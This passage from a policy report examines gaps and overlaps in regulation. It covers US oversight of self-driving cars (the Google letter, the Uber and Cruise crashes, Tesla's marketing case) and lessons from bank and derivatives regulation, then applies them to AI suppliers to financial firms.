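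In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the agency's standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and Google's car would have no such person. NHTSA (2016) answered in February that it would treat the driving system as the "driver", since no occupant could drive the car. The decision got wide attention, including in the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016), but the letter gave Google less than the coverage suggested.

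The brake standard required a foot control. NHTSA accepted that Google's software might stop the car perfectly well without one, but it could not drop the requirement, because an agency may use an interpretation to explain a rule but not to change it. The headlamp standard raised a similar problem, because it required a switch that the driver could move by hand or foot. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that the software could count as the driver here too, but it had no test for whether something was "visible" to a program, so it could not conclude that the car complied. Where interpretation could not resolve the problem, NHTSA told Google in its letter to wait for new rules or seek an exemption by showing that its design was equally safe.

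The letter also described the driving system as an item of motor vehicle equipment, which made the driver part of the car for federal purposes. That strengthened NHTSA's claim to regulate driving software, but the federal standards still blocked unusual cabin designs without requiring the software to drive well. Waymo later put its system into ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals, which met every standard and needed no federal permission.

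### Recalls and crash reports

NHTSA can also act against a safety defect even if the vehicle meets every standard. The manufacturer must then recall the vehicles and fix them, often through a software update. This power suits driving software fairly well because it covers any unreasonable risk, including ones that no rule mentions. But NHTSA can use it only after a defect has appeared, usually in crashes or complaints, and the agency has learned about them.

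For years NHTSA depended on owners, news reports and the companies themselves for information about crashes. On 29 June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report specified crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise, the version in force in 2023 required companies to report a crash within one day of learning of it and to update the report on the tenth day. Companies had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, and those that left things out faced civil penalties for each day of violation. In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the order and extended the one-day deadline to five days.

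### State permits

States can act before a crash, because they decide who may use their roads. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, counted 29 states with some policy on automated vehicles and 21 with no rules on testing them.

California had the strictest system the NTSB examined. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a person in the car, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately authorises paid rides. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and the state had asked each for more information before granting it.

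Arizona set very few requirements for testing self-driving cars. A 2015 executive order required only that a person inside or outside the car be able to direct it if necessary. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required a written statement from companies that tested with nobody inside, but the state had no process for checking it.

Companies could choose between these systems, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Within about a day, Uber loaded the cars onto trucks and sent them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

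Permits can also distort what companies do. California made companies report each year how often a human or the system itself switched off the automation. Critics cited by the NTSB warned that a company could improve its figures by leaving the system in control in riskier situations.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not classify her correctly or predict that she would cross. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system drove, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber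 had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The remaining operator was streaming a television show and spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone.

Neither regulator's rules covered any of this. The Volvo met every federal standard, and Uber broke none by disabling its emergency braking, which was not required. NHTSA had no standard for the driving system. It asked developers for voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Sixteen developers had sent one, while 62 held testing permits in California. Arizona's new order asked for a statement only if no one was in the car, and Uber's car had an operator. In effect, Arizona relied on the operator and the federal government relied on the certified Volvo, while nobody checked whether the operator and the software were safe together.

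In its November 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. It found that the traditional division between vehicles and drivers "may not be easily applicable" to test vehicles, since it might be unclear whether the person or the computer was in control. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, and Arizona to require an application from every company testing there. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second". The Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar conflict when it had a legal duty both to promote flying and to regulate it.

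In a March 2020 letter, NHTSA (2020) declined to require disclosure, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to advance safety. The letter did not argue that the agency lacked the authority. In *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, the NTSB again asked for a requirement. In June 2021, under a new president, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, using investigative powers in the same Act. The federal half of the gap therefore looks more like a choice than a limit in the statute, although the Act's system of self-certification did prevent NHTSA from demanding approval in advance.

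Politics also explains much of what the states did. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash, but as of November 2019 any other company could still test there the way Uber had. Pennsylvania, which was subject to the same federal law, published testing guidance within four months of the crash. Its officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

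### San Francisco, October 2023

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked for safety requirements first, but it could not grant or refuse permits itself. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney described the commission and the DMV as having overlapping jurisdiction.

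On 2 October a human driver hit a woman at a junction in the city, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to California DMV (2023), the video shown at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it only from another government agency, which its order does not name. NHTSA received the full video on the day of the meeting, but Cruise's written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 11 October omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November. The two regulators had therefore seen different accounts of the same crash, and the DMV discovered the omission because another agency was also looking into the crash.

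| Body | Basis for acting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | State permits | Suspended both driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Authority over paid rides | Settled with Cruise for $112,500 in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Federal vehicle safety law | Oversaw a recall of all 950 cars in November 2023; fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | Criminal law on false records | Settled a charge for $500,000 in 2024 |

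The state acted fastest. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation and a finding that the cars were not safe for the public among the grounds for suspension. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its cars could return. The recall, by contrast, was a software update that Cruise designed, Newsday reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the commission's settlement concerned what Cruise had told it about the crash. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company keeps to agreed terms.

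NHTSA's consent order with Cruise shows how far a vehicle regulator can move into supervising a driver. The order required Cruise to report its software updates and known traffic violations, including those that drew no citation, every 90 days for at least two years. A state would normally keep such a record on a human driver, but NHTSA obtained it because it classed the driving system as motor vehicle equipment. The order had little practical effect because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

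### Tesla and the definition of "autonomous"

California's permit rules apply only to "autonomous" vehicles, meaning those that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring them. Tesla sold systems called Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but it told the DMV that they were Level 2 and that the driver remained responsible. Tesla owners could therefore use the software on California's streets without Tesla holding a permit or filing the reports the DMV required from Waymo and Cruise. The DMV accepted Tesla's position at first, but in early 2022 it told a state senator that it was reconsidering.

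The state then brought a case about Tesla's advertising. The DMV licenses carmakers and dealers, and licence holders may not mislead buyers. From May 2021 Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability misleading. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as describing "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity" in naming.

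The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty in December. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), and kept both licences.

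The DMV won by showing that Tesla's cars could not drive themselves, but for the same reason the cars fell outside its permit rules. Like the officials who seized the elixir in 1937 over its name, the DMV could act against a product's label more easily than against the product. The case changed what Tesla calls its software in California but did not change the software.

Federal regulators did more here. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA (2020) responded that June. NHTSA opened an investigation the next year, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Four months later NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

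### Federal rules and preemption in late 2026

On 25 June 2026, more than ten years after the letter to Google, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, names Tesla's Cybercab and the vehicles of Amazon-owned Zoox as the main beneficiaries.

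Until new rules are final, a company with an unconventional design needs an exemption, which lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted one in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle with no seats. Zoox received one in July 2026, which Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin, Texas, without an exemption, and Techdirt reported in September that NHTSA was investigating. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, interpreted the investigation as a sign that NHTSA was frustrated with Tesla, since the Zoox case had made clear that it expects companies to apply.

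These steps remove obstacles that the old standards created. NHTSA has also begun work on regulating how well automated vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road. The agency plans to ask the public how to test a driving system's competence objectively and repeatably. Competence is much harder to measure than braking distance, and no such requirement is in force. Also in July, the department urged companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy published a national strategy, for which the department's slogan is "at the speed of Trump", according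 to Guthrie (2026) in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*. In the strategy, Duffy promises both to prioritise safety and to cut red tape, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

The progress of these rules affects the states because federal law can preempt, or displace, state law on the same matter. Under the 1966 Act, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not keep a different one for that aspect. No federal standard covers driving ability, so California's permits have been fairly safe from challenge. If NHTSA adopts one, companies could argue that a state permit is a competing vehicle standard, and states would answer that they are licensing a driver. Nobody has had to settle that question yet.

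Congress has tried to settle the division of authority in advance. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems and greatly raised the limit on exemptions. The Senate's version stalled. Guthrie (2026), in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*, reports that the American Trucking Associations now supports a Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, which aims to keep vehicle rules the same in every state. Congress often changes vehicle safety law through the large transport funding bills it passes every few years. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) describes the latest, the BUILD America 250 Act, as a bipartisan $580 billion proposal for 2027 to 2031.

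States are meanwhile writing more rules of their own. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing to ordinary use. Texas had required very little of companies since 2017, but a law it passed in 2025 makes them get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. Many of the complaints come from cities, which have the least power. After traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut, San Francisco took its concerns about Waymo to the federal government (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

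### The case for the split

Defenders of this arrangement argue that it allowed states to experiment. A single federal licence in 2016 might have frozen the technology at an early stage, or approved Uber's system for the whole country. Under the split, a bad decision in Arizona did not bind Pennsylvania. Strict rules did not drive the industry out of California, which had issued more than 60 testing permits by early 2019. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh under Pennsylvania's new guidance, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour.

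The safety record also gives this view some support. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. The estimate has a wide margin of error because serious crashes are rare, but other categories of injury crash were also much less frequent. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that because the cars are safe, the greater danger is delay, and blames the lawyers who profit from ordinary crashes. If that is right, a gap in regulation that let Waymo expand may have saved lives.

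Waymo's record is weaker evidence about the regulators, because federal law would have let a more careless company put the same kind of car on the road. If states' different rules are treated as an experiment, the people who bore the risk in Tempe had not agreed to take part. An experiment also needs someone to measure the results, and in 2019 the NTSB found that no comprehensive study had compared the safety effects of different states' rules.

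Companies have carried out recalls quickly. Cruise updated every car within about a month of its crash. It is less certain that the updates fix the faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in every state. Austin's school district had reported that the cars were still doing this after an earlier software update. In mid-2026 NHTSA still listed as open a 2020 NTSB recommendation that it consider school buses when examining developers' safety reports.

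## Choosing a regulator: lessons from banks and derivatives

Uber had to move its test cars to Arizona to avoid California's permit rules, but an American bank can change its regulator without moving, by changing its charter, the licence that lets it operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. A bank with a state charter has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Until 2011, a savings bank that mainly made home loans could instead hold a charter from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

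Some of these regulators had a financial reason to attract banks. The OCC and the OTS were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, so they lost revenue when a large bank switched to another regulator's charter. In some years, Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of the OTS's revenue.

Congress also divided financial products among regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. A firm can therefore sometimes change regulators by redesigning a contract.

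### Securities and futures

Congress created the CFTC in 1974, when most futures were for farm goods, and gave it exclusive authority over futures on nearly anything. In 1975 the CFTC approved futures on mortgage securities guaranteed by Ginnie Mae, a federal agency. The SEC objected because the underlying product was a security. In 1981 the SEC approved options on the same securities, and the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1982 that the SEC had no authority to approve the options.

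The two chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, negotiated an accord that Congress soon wrote into law. It gave the SEC authority over options on securities and stock indexes, and the CFTC authority over futures on broad stock indexes. The chairmen could not agree on who should regulate futures on a single company's shares, so the accord banned those futures.

Both the SEC and the CFTC had reasons to care about single-stock futures. Buying one is much like buying the share with borrowed money, but futures traders could put down a smaller deposit, and the SEC's restrictions on insider trading did not apply to them. CFTC oversight would therefore have let traders get around the SEC's rules. The agencies' chairmen meant their ban on the product to be temporary, but it lasted until December 2000, when Congress gave the two agencies joint authority. The ban probably did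 little harm, since traders could build something similar out of options, and the main American exchange for single-stock futures, OneChicago, never grew large and closed in 2020.

The accord did not settle who would regulate later inventions. In 1989 the SEC approved "index participations", contracts that tracked a basket of shares and had no expiry date. Futures exchanges sued again. In an opinion by Judge Frank Easterbrook, the same appeals court acknowledged that the contracts fit neither category neatly but decided that they were futures, so stock exchanges could not sell them.

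### Derivatives outside both agencies

American law required futures to trade on an exchange. By the 1990s banks were selling derivatives directly to their clients, mostly swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments such as fixed and variable interest. If a court decided that a swap was a future, the contract might be unenforceable because it had not been traded on an exchange. In 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps from the exchange requirement.

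In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, published a paper in which she asked whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed rules on matters such as disclosure, record-keeping and capital, but proposed none. On the same day Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing grave concern. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, argued against Born before Congress, and so did the large dealers. In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed under its derivatives positions, and the Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. Congress still froze the CFTC's work on swaps the following month, and Born left office in 1999.

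Born's opponents had a reasonable legal argument that the CFTC could cast doubt on trillions of dollars of existing contracts by suggesting that swaps might be futures. But Congress could have removed that doubt with a law that confirmed the contracts were valid and kept a regulator in charge. Instead, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 put most swaps between institutions outside the CFTC's authority and barred the SEC from regulating them as securities, except in some cases of fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied.

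Credit default swaps might still have been regulated as insurance. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower fails to repay, much as an insurer would. But New York's insurance department had advised in 2000 that a swap was not insurance if the buyer could collect without having lost anything. Most credit default swaps were therefore not regulated as futures, securities or insurance.

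The market grew from a face value of about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008, although the sums at risk were far smaller. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, called the 2000 law a key turning point, but all four of its Republican members dissented from the report. However much the law contributed to the crisis, this case supports the political explanation of mandates. The CFTC had at least an arguable claim to the market, powerful officials did not want it to act, and Congress then rewrote the statute to suit them.

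### Countrywide and AIG

Countrywide was the largest mortgage lender in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In March 2007 the bank switched to a savings charter, which put both under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Having one regulator instead of two is a legitimate reason to switch, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that an internal Countrywide briefing had described the OTS's supervision of parent companies as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve's. The OTS was known for being less intrusive, and in 2003 its director had posed for photographers with a chainsaw and a stack of paper representing regulations.

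Countrywide's switch of regulators in March 2007 is good evidence that firms choose lenient regulators, but weak evidence that the choice ruined the company. Countrywide had already made most of its worst loans under the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and Bank of America bought it in 2008.

States regulated the insurance companies owned by AIG, one of the world's largest insurers. Its derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, was not an insurance company, and the 2000 law kept the SEC and the CFTC from regulating most of its swaps. Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, the OTS supervised the whole group. European regulators accepted the OTS in that role, which spared AIG closer supervision in Europe.

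The unit sold credit default swaps that protected banks against losses on bundles of loans. In June 2008 these contracts covered about $441 billion, of which roughly $58 billion involved bundles containing subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit. AIG had to hand over cash if the bundles lost value or if its own credit rating fell. No regulator required the unit to hold reserves against its swaps, as insurers must against the policies they sell. When rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, it could not meet the demands for cash. The Federal Reserve agreed the next day to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion. By the end of 2012 the government had recovered its money with a profit.

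Officials disagreed about whether anyone had been responsible for overseeing the unit. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators in March 2009 that AIG had exploited a huge gap in regulation and that nobody oversaw it. Two days later Scott Polakoff, the acting head of the OTS, testified that his agency did have authority over the unit and should accept some of the blame. The OTS was poorly equipped to use that authority, since most of its staff specialized in savings banks. John Reich, its director during the crisis, told the commission that even in September 2008 he did not know the size of AIG's liability on the swaps.

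A regulator with the right expertise might not have prevented AIG's losses. The company's life insurers, which the states supervised, lost more than $20 billion by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage products.

### What Congress changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and divided its work among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. It moved consumer protection duties from seven agencies into a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which some people now cite as a model for an AI agency. It also brought swaps under regulation, requiring dealers to report them and put many through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties.

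The Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the financial regulators meet under the Treasury secretary to watch for risks that no single member would notice or be responsible for. By a two-thirds vote, the council can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It designated AIG, Prudential, GE Capital and MetLife this way. MetLife persuaded a judge to overturn its designation in 2016, and by 2018 the council had released the other three. The council must look for risks that fall between regulators, but it can assign one to a regulator only if its members agree, and their views change with each administration.

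In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress kept the SEC and the CFTC separate and divided swaps between them. The SEC regulates swaps on a single company's debt, and the CFTC regulates swaps on broad indexes of companies' debts. Treasury officials under President George W. Bush had recommended merging the agencies in 2008. But the agriculture committees in both chambers oversee the CFTC, because it grew out of the regulation of grain futures, while the banking and financial services committees oversee the SEC. With a merger, the agriculture committees would have lost their authority over a large industry, and their members would have lost the attention and campaign donations that come with it. Barney Frank, who steered the Act through the House, left a merger out of it. He introduced a bill for one in 2012, but it did not pass.

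Defenders of the division say that futures markets mainly serve farmers, airlines and others who want to fix their costs, and that a regulator focused on investors would neglect them. This is a reason to keep a specialist office, but it seems a weaker reason to divide swaps on corporate debt between two agencies.

### A bank's AI and the company that supplies it

If a bank uses an outside company's language model to screen loan applications, regulators have plenty of authority over the bank. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at most federal financial regulators thought their existing powers were generally sufficient, because lending and safety laws apply whether or not a firm uses AI. The OCC had issued 17 formal demands for banks to correct AI-related problems since fiscal year 2020. Examiners now ask about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's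 *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

Fewer agencies can examine the supplier. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC may inspect certain services that outside companies perform for a bank, just as they could if the bank did the work itself. This power covers the service, so examiners could look at how the model screens the bank's applicants, but probably not at how the developer trained the model or what the developer sells to other industries.

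If a credit union, a lender owned by its members, buys the same service, its regulator cannot examine the supplier. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can only ask the credit union how it manages the supplier. Congress gave the NCUA the power to examine suppliers in 1998 to deal with the Year 2000 computer problem, and let it expire at the end of 2001. The GAO has recommended restoring it since 2015. The NCUA's chairman replied that the power might reduce the services available to credit unions. Credit unions depend on outside suppliers more than large banks do, because most cannot afford to build AI themselves.

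| Firm using the model | Who supervises its use of AI | Who can examine the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC, for services to the bank |
| State bank | State agency, with the Federal Reserve or FDIC | The federal supervisor, for services to the bank |
| Federal credit union | National Credit Union Administration | No financial regulator, on the credit union's behalf |
| Broker or investment adviser | SEC | Mostly nobody; the SEC works through the firm |
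| UK bank | Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority | The same regulators and the Bank of England, if the Treasury has designated the supplier |

The failure of a supplier used by hundreds of banks could hit all of them at once. The GAO also describes "herding", in which firms that rely on similar models or data make the same decisions and amplify a boom or a crash, though market participants dispute how likely this is. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has an AI working group that shares information on such risks. The Council's power over nonbank companies covers only those that do mainly financial business, so it could not use that power on an AI developer, however many banks relied on the developer's model.

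Regulators have not always looked hard for powers they already have. In 2020 the White House budget office asked agencies to list the statutes that let them regulate AI. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues found in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* that only the health department had answered in detail. They also counted nine financial bodies whose existing powers might apply to AI. Even so, official AI documents give finance relatively little coverage, as a later section shows.

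### Model risk guidance without generative AI

Under guidance dating from 2011, American regulators expected banks to test the mathematical models they used for lending and trading, have independent staff check them and monitor them in use. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new version is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

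The guidance would therefore apply if the bank in the example screened applicants with an older statistical program. It would not apply to a language model doing the same job, even though the model's errors may be harder to find. The regulators did not claim that they lacked authority over language models, and they said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of such systems.

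The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that the exclusion does not relieve a bank of its general duty to operate safely. The OCC has since partly filled the gap with a framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It addresses human control, testing and outside suppliers, and suggests how to rank uses by risk. The umbrella group for state regulators published its own questions and risk tiers in September.

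How strictly examiners will apply any of this is uncertain. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six unnamed people who said that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. But federal regulators have made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to reverse those policies, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have also asked Congress to act.

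### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

A trading app can learn which messages make a customer trade more often, which may earn money for the firm but lose it for the customer. In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules on such conflicts of interest. The rules would have covered brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, when dealing with investors (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the conflicts, whereas ordinary practice often lets them continue after disclosing a conflict.

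The proposal defined the technology so broadly that critics said it would cover a spreadsheet, and freewritings.law (2025) calls the proposal extremely controversial. On 12 June 2025, under a new president and a new chairman, the SEC withdrew it along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) says that the agency does not intend to finish these rules and would need a new proposal to pursue them.

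The SEC's statute did not change between 2023 and 2025, so the withdrawal of its analytics proposal looks political. The law may still have mattered, because the proposal relied on a part of the Dodd-Frank Act that a federal appeals court interpreted narrowly in striking down SEC rules on private investment funds in June 2024. Brokers and advisers still owe their customers the older duties of care and loyalty, whatever software they use.

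### Critical third parties in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has dealt with suppliers more directly. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England (including its Prudential Regulation Authority) and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee the company. They can demand information, assess the company's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it.

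The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to designated companies (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026), so they bound nobody for 18 months. The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, criticised the delay and asked the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the committee said 75% of British financial firms were using AI.

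In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the Treasury Committee's claim that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She wrote that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure threatened financial stability. The Bank's evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in ways that posed such a threat, though she expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

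The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the British or European cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer. The regulators have yet to decide how to charge for this oversight, and comments are due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

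Oversight covers only the systemic services a company provides to finance. A model that a bank rents through a designated cloud might count if the regulators treat it as part of such a service. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes the regime as focused on resilience, which suits outages better than bad models. A model could lead every bank to misjudge the same borrowers without any disruption to service. Breeden's letter treats herding separately, through simulations of AI agents that trade with one another. Banks remain responsible for the models they use.

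### AI companies that avoid a rule

The clearest case of an AI company designing a product around a rule is Nvidia's response to US chip export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 with slower connections, and said openly that it met the government's test. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the connection-speed limit with other performance tests, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she would control it as soon as the next day. Nvidia obeyed the rule each time, so whether this counts as arbitrage or ordinary compliance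 depends on whether the limit or its purpose matters more.

The motive is harder to establish when a company chooses a legal category, as Tesla did with driver assistance and Slingshot did with wellness. Tesla's cars did need a driver, and a company may market a wellness app because it wants to sell one.

Meta's case presents the same difficulty. The EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Meta calls its Llama models open source, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users need its permission to use them. The European Commission said in July 2025 that a licence with such a restriction does not qualify for the exemption. Meta had been using the label since 2023, before the Act was final, so the label also had commercial uses and does not prove that Meta was trying to avoid the law. In 2024 Meta took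 a more direct step, withholding some of its models from Europe and blaming unpredictable regulation there.

There is even less evidence from finance. Between 2019 and 2023 the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks and found that some had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks and looser controls. The GAO, which describes the review, does not suggest that the banks were trying to escape scrutiny. The SEC brought at least eight AI cases in 2023 and 2024. Its cases tend to involve companies overstating their use of AI rather than playing it down, and some of the companies charged had falsely claimed to use AI.

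## Shared responsibility: spreading AI across existing regulators

A bank examiner who checks a language model sees only one bank's use of it. The developer may sell the same model to hospitals, schools and toy makers, each of which answers to a different regulator or to none. A government can create a dedicated body to regulate AI, or it can tell existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The United States and the United Kingdom have mostly done the latter, and even the EU leaves much of the enforcement of its AI law to national bodies that predate it.

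### The case for sector expertise

How much harm an AI system can do depends largely on where people use it. An image classifier's mistakes are a nuisance in a photo album but dangerous in a cancer clinic. An FDA reviewer knows how many missed tumours a hospital can catch by other means, and a bank examiner knows how bad lending decisions lead to losses. A single AI regulator would have to hire both kinds of expert, and would still need to agree with the FDA on which agency had final authority over X-ray software.

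Existing regulators also have inspectors, legal powers and working relationships with companies. A new body needs legislation, which took Congress nine years in the case of tobacco. A law specific to AI can also treat equal harms unequally, because an unfair loan refusal harms the applicant just as much when the bank used a simple formula instead of AI. Any such law must also define AI, which creates a new boundary to argue over, as happened with the SEC's proposal on predictive analytics.

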